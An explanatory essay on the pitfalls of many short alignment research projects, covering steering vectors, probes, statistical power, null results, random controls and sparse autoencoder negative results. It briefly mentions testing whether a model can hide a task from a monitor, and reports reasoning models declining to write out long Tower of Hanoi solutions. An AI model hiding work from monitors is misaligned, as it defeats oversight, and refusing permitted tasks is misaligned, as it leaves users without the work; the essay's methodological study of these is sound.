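# Low-quality output and false lessons from many rapid alignment research projects

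## Why newcomers to alignment run many short projects

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when the systems do not. Some of this work is theoretical, and the empirical work consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In an experiment, a researcher chooses inputs or changes the model or its training, measures what the model does, and asks whether the measurement supports a broader claim.

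Experienced people in the field often advise newcomers to start running experiments within weeks, and to run many of them. These are usually rapid projects, self-contained pieces of research that take between one day and about two weeks. Apart Research, which organises weekend research hackathons, counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports across 45 events by November 2025. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, a free online course, participants start from an existing paper or tool and publish a write-up after 25 hours of work.

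Newcomers to alignment have good reasons to run many short projects. The problems with doing so are fairly predictable, and most come from drawing stronger conclusions than two weeks of work can support.

### What a rapid project looks like

Interpretability is the branch of alignment research that studies how models work internally. It suits beginners because many of its experiments are quick and need little computing power. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. With an open model, whose files anyone can download, a researcher can record or change the activations while the model runs.

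A probe is a simple classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that takes a language model's activations as input and gives a probability that the text has some property. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts the weights until the probe's output separates the two groups.

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explains how a beginner can build a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its output. The beginner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs both sets through GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI model. They average the activations at a middle layer for each set and subtract the sad average from the happy one. Adding the difference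 back in while GPT-2 Small writes should make its output more cheerful, and another language model can score whether it did.

If the score goes up, the steering trick worked for one concept on one model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism about steering faded when researchers found that its effect varied substantially with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. A beginner with 64 prompts and GPT-2 Small can't see that variation. Both that paper and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) report that measurable properties of the activations used to build a vector, such as how well the positive and negative examples separate, help predict whether it will work.

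A typical rapid project repeats a published result on a small model (one cheap enough for a single person to experiment on), then adds something. Ivan Wiryadi did one on the BlueDot course in January 2026. Participants spread 25 hours of work, less than one ordinary working week, over five weeks.

He started with probes that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had trained to flag conversations that could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on artificial examples, using the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, and tested them on quite different data, including real medical dialogues. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best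 probe caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught about 55%.

Wiryadi (2026) tested whether such probes still work in a language absent from their training data, using two much smaller models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. He translated the test sets into Indonesian and ran the probes without retraining them. He measured the chance that a probe scores a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama, this fell from 0.905 to 0.896, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. On Gemma, it fell from 0.897 to 0.887. The drop from artificial training examples to realistic text was far bigger, between 6% and 13%, and Wiryadi concluded that this was the more pressing problem for deploying the probes.

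He then studied the probes' mistakes with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, some of which people can name. On Llama, certain features appeared 10–15% more often in the errors than in the correct answers. The same analysis on Gemma produced nothing useful. In a few dozen hours, he had replicated a finding, made a new measurement and obtained a null result. That is good progress for the time spent, though several of the results need careful interpretation.

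### Nanda's three stages

Nanda's guide is the fullest statement of the case for working this way. He divides a newcomer's path into three stages.

The first stage covers the basics and lasts at most a month. The newcomer writes a small language model from scratch, learns a few core techniques (including probes), and moves on without waiting to feel ready. Nanda thinks academic types in particular tend to waste months reading.

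Nanda then recommends spending two to four weeks on what he calls throwaway mini-projects. Each lasts one to five days, which allows for two to twenty projects. He tells people not to worry about finding the best idea or writing anything up, and suggests extending a known paper or playing with a strange behaviour until it starts to make sense.

In the last stage, the projects become sprints of one to two weeks. Each sprint ends with a post-mortem (a written review of what happened and why) and a decision to continue or change project. Nanda's default is to change unless the work is going really well. Someone who never found a project worth continuing would complete six to thirteen sprints in three months. The purpose of the sprints is to find a longer project.

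The stages are based on a view of how people learn research. Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes people to find out whether they did well, and advises learning the skills with the fastest feedback first.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; reading the result of a single experiment |
| Days | Grasping the field's main concepts; exploring a problem without getting stuck; writing up results |
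| Weeks | Choosing which experiment to run next; deciding whether to continue or change project; spotting a bad idea without having to try it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Nanda identifies slower skills within the faster ones. Reading a plot takes minutes, but noticing that it doesn't support the intended claim is, on his account, a slow skill. So is catching a subtle bug that leaves the code running and the numbers plausible. A newcomer can therefore become fluent at producing results some time before they are any good at telling which are real.

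### The argument for volume

Newcomers most want to develop research judgment, which practitioners also call research taste. It means making good decisions about questions with no obvious right answer, such as which problem to pick, which experiment to run and when to stop. Nobody seems to know how to teach it directly. People appear to learn it from examples, by making a choice, seeing how it turned out and adjusting.

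If so, the number of examples matters. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, wrote in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that finding out whether an idea was good often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Someone who finishes a project every two weeks gets about twenty-five a year.

Short projects also limit the time lost to a bad start. Nanda tells beginners that their first project was probably badly chosen, which is a good reason not to spend six months on it. He adds that novices tend to become confident in their ideas well before they can tell which ones deserve it, and that it is useful to be sure of an idea and then see it fail once or twice. Learning this in a week wastes far less time than learning it in a year. Newcomers also find out sooner whether they like the work. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area,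 Nanda replied that most people would learn more about their fit from a weekend on a small project than from a lot of reading and thinking.

Short projects have recently become easier to run. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test a new question by building something clumsy himself or asking a student to run a quick check. He now gets a first answer with an AI coding agent and a few days of computing time. A beginner with the same tools can get first answers just as fast, but may not know, as Papailiopoulos did, which questions are worth asking.

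This case is reasonable, and it rests on mentors' experience. Nanda describes his guide as deliberately opinionated, and Olah says he is hardly an expert and readers should treat his suggestions cautiously. Neither compares people who did many short projects with similar people who did a few long ones.

### The slowest skill

The main argument for running many short projects is that they build research judgment, but judgment about ideas is in the bottom row of Nanda's table, where feedback takes months. A two-week project can't deliver that feedback sooner. It can show that the code ran, whether an effect appeared on one model, and perhaps that the question was more muddled than it looked. Whether the idea was good may still be unclear when the next project starts. Newcomers hope to learn from their choice of ideas, but many of their twenty-five outcomes a year only answer smaller questions.

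Nanda tells beginners to ignore research taste for now and work around the lack of it, for instance by borrowing an idea from a mentor or making a modest extension to a paper. For feedback on taste, Olah suggests exercises that take less effort than a project, such as having a respected mentor rate a list of ideas from one to ten. He recommends short projects for a different problem, which is that some people wait for a brilliant insight before doing any hands-on work.

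BlueDot Impact's 2026 post *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends letting AI write all of the code in a 30-hour project so that the time goes to research taste, which it describes as the one skill worth training in that time. But BlueDot Impact's guide for software engineers, which covers projects of under a week, tells readers not to get bogged down in novelty because good taste takes months to develop.

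Part of the disagreement is about what the word covers. The post on AI-written code uses it to mean choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing and revising one's hunches after a surprise. A newcomer can go through these steps several times in 30 hours, and more repetitions probably help. It is much less clear that a string of short projects teaches someone to pick a problem that will still look worthwhile in a year.

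### Four ways it goes wrong

Newcomers can draw false lessons about an idea, a method or their own ability when a project's results are weaker evidence than they seem. In one common case, a newcomer finds an effect in one small model and believes it, but nobody checks whether it recurs. In another, the newcomer finds no effect and decides that the idea is bad, or that they are bad at research, when the experiment may have been too weak or too buggy to detect one.

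The other two failures build up over many projects. Unpolished write-ups accumulate faster than anyone can check them, so readers struggle to tell which are solid. And some people start a new project every fortnight and never reach the questions that take longer. Nanda warns against switching between ideas so often that one never learns to get unstuck. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, announced a residency in August 2026 with 6 to 24 months of support, arguing that the field's foundational problems often take years.

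How much this matters depends on the project's purpose. Some projects are exercises meant to make the researcher more capable. An exercise can still succeed after a wrong result if the researcher works out why it was wrong. It fails if they learn a false lesson, even if every number is correct. Wiryadi would have learned a false lesson by concluding, from one search on Gemma that found nothing, that sparse autoencoders are no use for studying errors.

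Other projects are contributions, which offer other people a claim to rely on. Their success doesn't depend on what the author learned. A contribution fails if its claim is false or if readers take the claim to be broader than it is, for example by citing a 1% drop in a probe's performance in Indonesian as proof that probes work in every language.

One project often has to serve as both practice and a research finding. BlueDot Impact suggests reproducing a single finding with a small tweak, which sounds like an exercise, and then spending at least a full day on the write-up and posting it where alignment researchers will see it. Publishing makes sense because it brings feedback, and BlueDot mentions hiring managers who made offers to candidates or fast-tracked them because of excellent projects. Apart Research openly uses its 48-hour hackathons as a filter. The strongest teams go on to four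 to six weeks of further work and then to a fellowship of four to six months. Both arrangements give newcomers a strong reason to present practice work as a finding.

Nanda makes write-ups optional for his mini-projects and pushes for public output only after sprints that went well. If AI wrote most of the code for the key experiments, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case a silly bug produced the result.

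## Reading a null result after two weeks

Many rapid projects end in a null result, meaning the experiment did not detect the effect it was designed to test for. The newcomer then has to decide how much the result counts against the idea, often with only a day or two left.

Suppose a small model admits to being unsure on 20% of a set of hard questions. A newcomer builds a steering vector, much like Nanda's happiness vector, to make it admit doubt more often. The vector raises the true rate to 30%, but the newcomer has to estimate this by experiment. They ask the model 100 questions without the vector and 100 with it, and the model admits doubt 20 times without it and 26 times with it. If the vector did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 31% of the time. That calculation is correct, but the newcomer wrongly concludes from it that steering doesn't affect how often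 a model admits doubt, writes this down, and starts another project.

### Five explanations, in the order to check them

| Possible explanation | In the steering example | Check before moving down a row |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | The code never adds the vector, or adds it in the wrong place | Run a vector that is known to work through the same code |
| A setup in which the effect could not appear | Answers stop after ten words, before the model would admit doubt | Read the outputs; tell the model outright to admit doubt and see if the score rises |
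| Too little data | 100 questions per condition | Calculate the chance of detecting the effect, then ask more questions |
| A badly tuned method | The vector is too weak, or the layer is a poor choice | Try a range of strengths and layers, using separate questions |
| A false idea | No vector built this way makes the model admit doubt more often | No single check settles this; it becomes more likely as the other explanations drop out |

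The order saves work because ten thousand more questions won't help if the code never adds the vector, and tuning a method isn't useful while the noise is larger than the differences between settings.

A positive control tests a case where the researcher already knows the effect exists, to check that the experiment can detect it. The steering project needs two. The first runs the happiness vector through the same code to check that the code can steer the model at all. The second tells the model in plain words to say when it is unsure, to check that the questions and the scoring can register a rise. If the happiness vector works but the plain instruction leaves the score at 20%, the steering code is probably fine and the problem is in the questions or the scoring. Scoring a few handwritten answers will then show whether the scorer recognises an admission of doubt.

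### Bugs that look like findings

Bugs that produce a believable null result do more harm than bugs that crash the program, because everybody notices a crash. After half a year of intensive study, one learner had set up attention wrongly in several experiments and concluded that it didn't do much. Attention lets a language model use information from earlier in the text, and nearly all leading models depend on it, so the conclusion was strange enough to question. If a newcomer had been testing their own idea, the same bug would probably have led them to abandon it, because the idea would have had no track record to make them doubt the result.

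Experienced people make these mistakes too. One researcher who advises junior colleagues recalls working on projects where the models' reasoning was switched off by accident. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do worse on many hard tasks without them. A null result from such an experiment would look like a limit of the model. Checking the average length of the reasoning takes a minute and would expose the error.

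AI agents that run experiments also mistake their own errors for evidence against an idea. The AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The task concerned training speed rather than alignment, but it produced an unusually full record of how the agents treated failed experiments. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports that the agent Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique, row normalisation, because of scaling bugs in its own code. Weaker agents generally took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad.

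Another agent, Kimi K3, handled a similar failure much better. It was testing SOAP, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The first run ended with a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the standard method (lower is better). To check for a bug in its code, K3 built a tiny separate problem that any working optimiser should solve. Plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, cut the error to under 1% of its starting size, while K3's version of SOAP left 79%. K3 found and fixed the fault, then returned to the real task. The loss fell to 3.57, still well above the standard method's, and K3 dropped SOAP.

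Both agents abandoned an idea after a bad result. K3's decision had far better support, because K3 had first shown that its code was broken and then that fixing the code wasn't enough. The fixed version might still have needed tuning, so this null result doesn't show that SOAP can't work.

### When the effect had no chance to appear

An experiment can run without bugs and still be unable to answer its question. A dispute about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how hard this can be to spot from the scores alone. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 disks need 32,767.

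In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers asked reasoning models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of disks, and the models wrote less on these puzzles than on easier ones. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

Within days, the blog post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* offered a more mundane explanation for part of the Apple study's result. It reran the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and examined the answers. From 9 disks upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that a full list of moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong solution without working through it. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the list. At 15 disks, the full answer was too long for any model in the Apple study to write out. Some versions of River Crossing,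 another puzzle in the study, had no solution.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models did very well at 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves, though there were too few trials for solid statistics. The Apple team answered objections of this kind by saying that the standard solutions are probably in the training data, so a correct program reveals little about reasoning.

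The refusals don't explain all the failures, however. The Apple team later removed the largest Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, and pointed out that the models already failed at 7 or 8 disks, well within their length limits. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around 8 disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the models never used up their 30,000-token budget, so length was not the main obstacle there either.

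The results for River Crossing were different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the model only on solvable versions, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs of travellers but struggled with some much smaller versions that allow few valid moves.

The original failures had at least four causes (refusal, lack of room for the answer, impossible puzzles and real mistakes), and all of them score zero. The same ambiguity arises when an alignment researcher tests whether a model can hide a task from a monitor. If the model never succeeds, it may be unable to, or it may have refused to try. A newcomer can read thirty transcripts in an afternoon, and doing so will often show which happened.

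### How much data a null needs

Suppose both positive controls pass. The next suspect is the sample size, and here the newcomer can do the arithmetic before running anything.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on how far the measured gap tends to stray from the true one. With 100 questions per condition and true rates of 20% and 30%, the standard deviation of the measured gap is

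√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 percentage points. The usual significance test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, requires a gap of about 12 points at this sample size. The true gap is 10. The newcomer therefore needs some luck, a measured gap at least a third of a standard deviation above the truth, and that happens about 37% of the time. In the other 63%, the experiment gives a null even though the vector works.

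With 294 questions per condition, the required gap falls to 7 points and the standard deviation to about 3.5. Power rises to 80%, a common minimum in the social sciences. Detecting smaller effects takes many more questions. If the vector raised the rate only from 20% to 25%, the newcomer would need roughly 1,100 questions per condition for the same power.

Asking the same questions in both conditions helps, because a question that always draws out doubt then adds equally to both counts. Suppose the vector adds an admission of doubt on 15% of the questions and removes one on 5%. The rate still rises from 20% to 30%, but a test that compares answers question by question has about 61% power with 100 questions.

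In *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, Paul Bogdan, a psychology and neuroscience postdoc who trained in interpretability at MATS, writes that researchers almost certainly don't need formal power calculations. Data is usually easy to collect in this field, so he recommends collecting more whenever a result is borderline. That works well for someone with a weakly positive result, who has a reason to keep going, but a null result provides no such reason, and the newcomer in the example has already moved on. Spending a minute on the calculation seems worthwhile in a two-week project.

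Bogdan also points out that adding data and retesting raises the false positive rate. A researcher who tests after every new data point, up to 100, and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Requiring p < 0.01 at each test brings the rate back to about 5%.

### How far a null should move belief

Power determines how likely a null result is if the effect is real. The newcomer instead wants to know how likely the effect is to be real, given a null result. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, and it is easiest to follow by counting projects.

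Imagine 100 projects like this one, and suppose the vector works in 50 of them. With 100 questions per condition, 63% of those 50 projects give a null, which is 31.5 projects. Of the 50 where the vector does nothing, 95% give a null, which is 47.5. The vector therefore works in 31.5 of the 79 projects that give a null, or 40%. A null should lower the newcomer's estimate that the vector works only slightly, from 50% to 40%.

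With 294 questions, only 10 of the 50 working vectors give a null result, so the newcomer's belief should fall to 10 / (10 + 47.5), or 17%. If the code works, that is a good reason to move on.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a bug hid any effect. Of the 50 projects with a working vector, 15 have the bug, and 95% of those give a null, the same rate as if the vector did nothing, for 14.25 nulls. The other 35 give a null 20% of the time, adding 7. After a null, the probability that the vector works is now 21.25 / (21.25 + 47.5), or 31%.

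A null result is weaker evidence when the experiment may have a bug, and a positive control restores most of its strength. Suppose the control fails in 90% of projects with such a bug and in 5% of projects without one. If the control passes, the chance of a bug drops from 30% to about 4%.

| Experiment | Chance of a null if the vector works | Belief that it works, after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions per condition, no bug | 63% | 40% |
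| 294 questions, no bug | 20% | 17% |
| 294 questions, 30% chance of a bug | 43% | 31% |
| Unlimited questions, 30% chance of a bug | 29% | 23% |
| 294 questions, positive control passes | 23% | 20% |
| 294 questions, positive control fails | 86% | 48% |

The 30% and the control's error rates are invented. Nobody seems to have measured how often bugs hide real effects in newcomers' projects, but the pattern holds for a wide range of numbers. With a 30% chance of a bug, extra data alone can't bring belief in the effect below 23%, while passing the control with 294 questions brings it to 20%. The control can't replace the data, though. With only 100 questions, passing it lowers belief only from 43% to 40%.

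Someone who thinks even odds are too generous can use the ratio instead. A null from the small, bug-free experiment multiplies the odds that the vector works by about 0.66, whatever they were before, and a null from the larger one multiplies them by 0.21. Repeating a failed experiment adds less than these ratios suggest if every repeat uses the same code, because one bug would spoil them all. (The odds that a positive result is true need a separate calculation, and what a null implies about the researcher is another question again.)

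### Prompts and seeds that vary

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. In practice, a newcomer short of time may get 100 questions by writing 20 and having a language model paraphrase each one four times. If the tested model's answer to one version expresses doubt, its answers to the other versions probably will too. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between answers to versions of the same question, the 100 questions provide about as much information as 45 independent ones, and power drops from 37% to about 19%.

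*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that, on real tests of language models, accounting for related questions made some standard errors more than three times as large as treating the questions as independent. When the standard error triples, 100 questions give about as much precision as 11 independent ones.

The problem is worse when researchers count each token as a separate data point. To illustrate this, Bogdan recorded a small model's activations at every token while it answered 50 questions, which gave him over 10,000 data points. A simple classifier could tell which answer a token came from more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. He was a little suspicious of that figure, but a different classifier still reached 65%. The effective sample size is therefore much closer to 50 than to 10,000. He usually averages the data within each answer and runs a simple test on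 the averages.

Training adds variation between seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness in a run. Suppose the newcomer fine-tunes the model to admit doubt instead of steering it, and the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. One training run per condition would give only about 29% power to detect the 10-point rise, even with unlimited questions. Five runs per condition would raise the power to nearly 90%, assuming the newcomer already knows how much the rate varies between seeds.

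In Prime Intellect's experiment, weaker agents dropped whole families of ideas after testing them on one seed. Stronger agents tested borderline ideas on three seeds, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Some agents also found that rerunning a recipe on the same seed changed the result slightly, but much less than changing the seed did, so they could compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller differences without extra runs.

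The usual 95% confidence interval tends to be too narrow for small evaluations, so a null result can appear to rule out effects that are still possible. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true values and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, it did so 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is modest at that size but grows as the number of questions falls.

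The usual way to calculate error bars fails when a behaviour never occurs, which is common in alignment experiments. If a model deceives its user in 0 of 20 trials, the error bar has zero width, as though the researcher had proved that the model never deceives users. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 16%. They also recommend simple Bayesian intervals and give short code for both.

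### A null result that taught something

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published null results on sparse autoencoders, the tool Wiryadi used to study his probes' mistakes. The results changed what the team worked on. Researchers had put a great deal of effort into sparse autoencoders without a good way to judge them, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes this as a critical challenge.

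Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a practical task in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-parameter model, then tested the probes on new kinds of requests, including jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards), which were absent from the training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to detect harmful intent itself rather than accidental patterns, and so to work better on the new requests.

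A probe using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but on the new requests it fell behind an ordinary probe on the raw activations, which scored 0.999 by the same measure Wiryadi used.

The null was informative largely because of that ordinary probe. It was the baseline, the simple existing method that a new method has to beat. It also served as a positive control, because it showed that the model's activations contained the information and that the team's data and scoring could reveal it. If both kinds of probe had failed, the team would have learned almost nothing about autoencoders.

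The team also had 3,850 test examples of the new kinds, so it could measure fairly small gaps. After a disappointing first result, Smith and colleagues checked whether bad tuning was the cause. They suspected that their autoencoders had missed features specific to conversation, because the autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own chat replies. They trained new ones on chat data and adapted the old ones to it. Both changes helped, but adapting the old ones closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe, and several further variations made no clear difference.

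To narrow down the cause, the team also trained ordinary probes on model activations rebuilt from the autoencoder's features. These probes did almost as well as probes on the original activations when the requests were familiar, but scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests. This suggests that the autoencoders discard some of the information the task needs.

The team listed several possible reasons for the failure and could not choose between them, such as that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat an ordinary probe at this task. The null result is therefore weaker evidence against the idea, which may not imply that autoencoders would win here.

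The comparison also wasn't entirely even, because the autoencoders had helped the team clean its data. For instance, they revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that cleaning, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect question marks.

Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change one's views much, and that their own would not have been enough to make them change direction. They moved away from basic research on autoencoders because other groups had found similar failures on other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on autoencoders with strong baselines and found no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their later, more rigorous results as substantially more negative than those in their first post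 a few months earlier.

A newcomer with two weeks can't train new autoencoders three different ways, but can usually run the obvious baseline. Wiryadi's failed search on Gemma is a useful comparison. The same analysis had found features on Llama, which is some evidence against a bug in the code. But he didn't know of any feature on Gemma that the search should have found. His null result doesn't show whether Gemma's autoencoders were poor, there were too few errors to study, or the errors had no common cause.

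### Wording a null so that it states what was ruled out

The first newcomer's note, that steering doesn't affect how often a model admits doubt, is too broad because it covers every steering vector and every model. The newcomer also took a failure to detect an effect as proof that there isn't one.

The second problem goes away if the note gives an interval instead of a verdict. The counts were 20 and 26 out of 100, a rise of 6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +17. An honest note would report those numbers and add that the experiment could not rule out either no change or the 10-point rise the newcomer hoped for, so readers could see that the question is still open.

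Suppose the newcomer then runs 294 questions per condition and counts 59 and 65. The measured rise is 2 points, with an interval from about −5 to +9. They could now write:

> With this vector applied at layer 12 and at one strength, the model admitted doubt 2 percentage points more often (95% interval −5 to +9). A rise of 10 points or more is therefore unlikely on these questions. The happiness vector worked in the same code, and a direct instruction to admit doubt raised the score. Other layers and strengths have not been tested.

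The interval justifies the second sentence, and the power calculation can't replace it. With 294 questions, a measured rise of 6 points would also count as a null, but its interval would reach about 13 points, so the 10-point rise would still be possible. The newcomer should also decide before the experiment how large a rise would matter, because someone who has already seen the interval can easily persuade themselves that they only cared about effects just outside it.

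Kantamneni and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way, writing that they "cannot discount" the usefulness of autoencoders on other tasks. Such phrases can be mere politeness, but a precise list of what a project tried is useful in practice. Prime Intellect found that the stronger agents revisited old negative results whenever the training recipe changed. Claude Opus 5 retried one setting under a new recipe and set a new record. An agent or a person can only do that if the earlier note records which recipe failed.

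## Checking a positive result from a small model

Suppose the steering experiment goes better. The newcomer asks 100 questions per condition, and the model admits doubt 20 times without the vector and 34 times with it. If the vector did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this big less than 3% of the time. The newcomer may conclude that the vector is at least 97% likely to work, and may stop checking because the experiment gave the result they hoped for.

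But the 3% is only how often a useless vector looks successful by chance. The probability that a successful-looking vector is useless also depends on what share of the ideas people test are good.

### How many positive results are true

If 1,000 rapid projects each test a different idea and 10% of the ideas are true, 100 projects test a true idea. With 100 questions per condition, power is 37%, so those projects produce 37 positive results. The other 900 projects produce 45, because 5% of false ideas pass the test by luck. Only 37 of the 82 positive results, or 45%, are therefore true.

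The 10% prior is a guess, and the share of positives that are true depends heavily on it. With the 50% prior used in the calculations for null results, 88% of positives would be true. That prior may be reasonable for a modest extension of a well-established paper. The most exciting results are also the most likely to be wrong, because an idea that would surprise experts probably has a prior of 10% or less.

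The calculation also counts an effect in either direction as a positive, since people who are exploring tend to find an explanation for either. If the newcomer had committed in advance to reporting only a rise, half the false positives would disappear and 62% of the remaining positives would be true.

Trying several versions of an experiment makes things worse. Suppose the newcomer tests the vector at five layers and reports the best one. If the five tests are independent and a true idea works at every layer, the chance of at least one positive rises from 37% to 90% for a true idea and from 5% to 23% for a false one. That makes 90 true positives and 204 false ones, so 31% are true. If a true idea works at only one of the five layers, the share drops to 19%. (Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so five real layers inflate the false positives less than five independent tests would.)

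Bugs can also produce positive results. Suppose 10% of the experiments have a bug that produces a positive whether or not the idea is true, such as a scorer that counts garbled answers as doubt. Even with a single test per idea, only 25% of positives would come from true ideas. One machine-learning researcher's rule of thumb, which isn't based on a published count, is that a surprising result in your own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug. Bugs would cause 80% of the positives in this example if about a quarter of the experiments had one, which is high but not absurd for code that a beginner wrote in a few days.

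Even when the effect is real, the first measurement is usually too big. The true rise in the example is 10 points, but the average measured rise in experiments that reach significance will be about 16, because smaller measured rises don't pass the test. A careful repeat will therefore tend to find a smaller effect, which doesn't mean the original finding was false.

### Six checks, cheapest first

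1. **Read random outputs.** Thirty from each condition will show whether the vector makes the model admit doubt when it should, or makes it add "I'm not sure" to everything.
2. **Search for bugs.** Adding the vector at zero strength should leave the rate at about 20%. If the rate rises anyway, the code is changing something else.
3. **Run a strong baseline and a random control.** The baseline here is a plain instruction to admit doubt. The control is a random vector of the same length.
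4. **Rerun with new seeds and new questions.** The newcomer should fix the layer and strength beforehand.
5. **Try a second model family.** A model of similar size from another developer will do.
6. **Try a larger model.** This may mean renting better hardware.

The first three checks often fit into an afternoon, and a result that fails one of them may not need the rest.

Reading examples is a useful check on datasets as well as outputs. One team studied whether people could recover facts that a model had supposedly unlearned. One of its four datasets paired random names with birthdays. A conference reviewer's comments led the team to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. On the corrected dataset, the team's method could no longer recover the facts. Sorting the list by name would have exposed the problem in a minute, but people rarely do this when a dataset gives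 them the result they expected.

### What random controls have overturned

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. One of them, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its activations on dangerous topics move towards a target vector. The method's developers at first thought this vector had to be meaningful. Follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well if it was large enough to disrupt the model.

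Dang, Pham and colleagues describe RMU as an effective method that steers towards a random target. Their mathematical analysis shows that the steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The effect was real, but the original explanation for it was wrong. A newcomer who skipped the random control could have spent several sprints looking for a more meaningful vector.

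A control can also replace the whole model with a random one. Sparse autoencoders had impressed many researchers because people could often say what their features stood for. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language.

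To score a feature, a separate language model described it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The test could give low scores, since they fell to nearly chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of its normal input.

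The random models' features were simpler, though, and tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes a feature easy to describe. In the trained models, features depended less on single words in later layers, but the random models showed no such trend. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" may therefore reflect the text and be weak evidence of what the model has learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of using features to edit a model's answers, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Each direction could still turn by about 37 degrees, which left some room to learn and makes this a weaker control.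 But other versions froze the random parts completely and were also competitive with fully trained autoencoders.

The same paper also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. A newcomer who reported only the 71% figure would have had a convincing positive result for a method that had failed to find most of the features.

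A rapid project can run these controls. Each autoencoder in *Sanity Checks* took about 12 hours to train on a single data-centre GPU, and a random steering vector takes almost no compute to generate.

### Rerunning the experiment and changing the model

If the code is sound, one good rerun is very informative. Suppose the newcomer repeats the experiment with 294 fresh questions per condition, which gives 80% power. A second positive raises the share of positive results that are true from 45% to 93%. If the first result was the best of five layers, a second positive from retesting only that layer raises the share from 31% to 88%.

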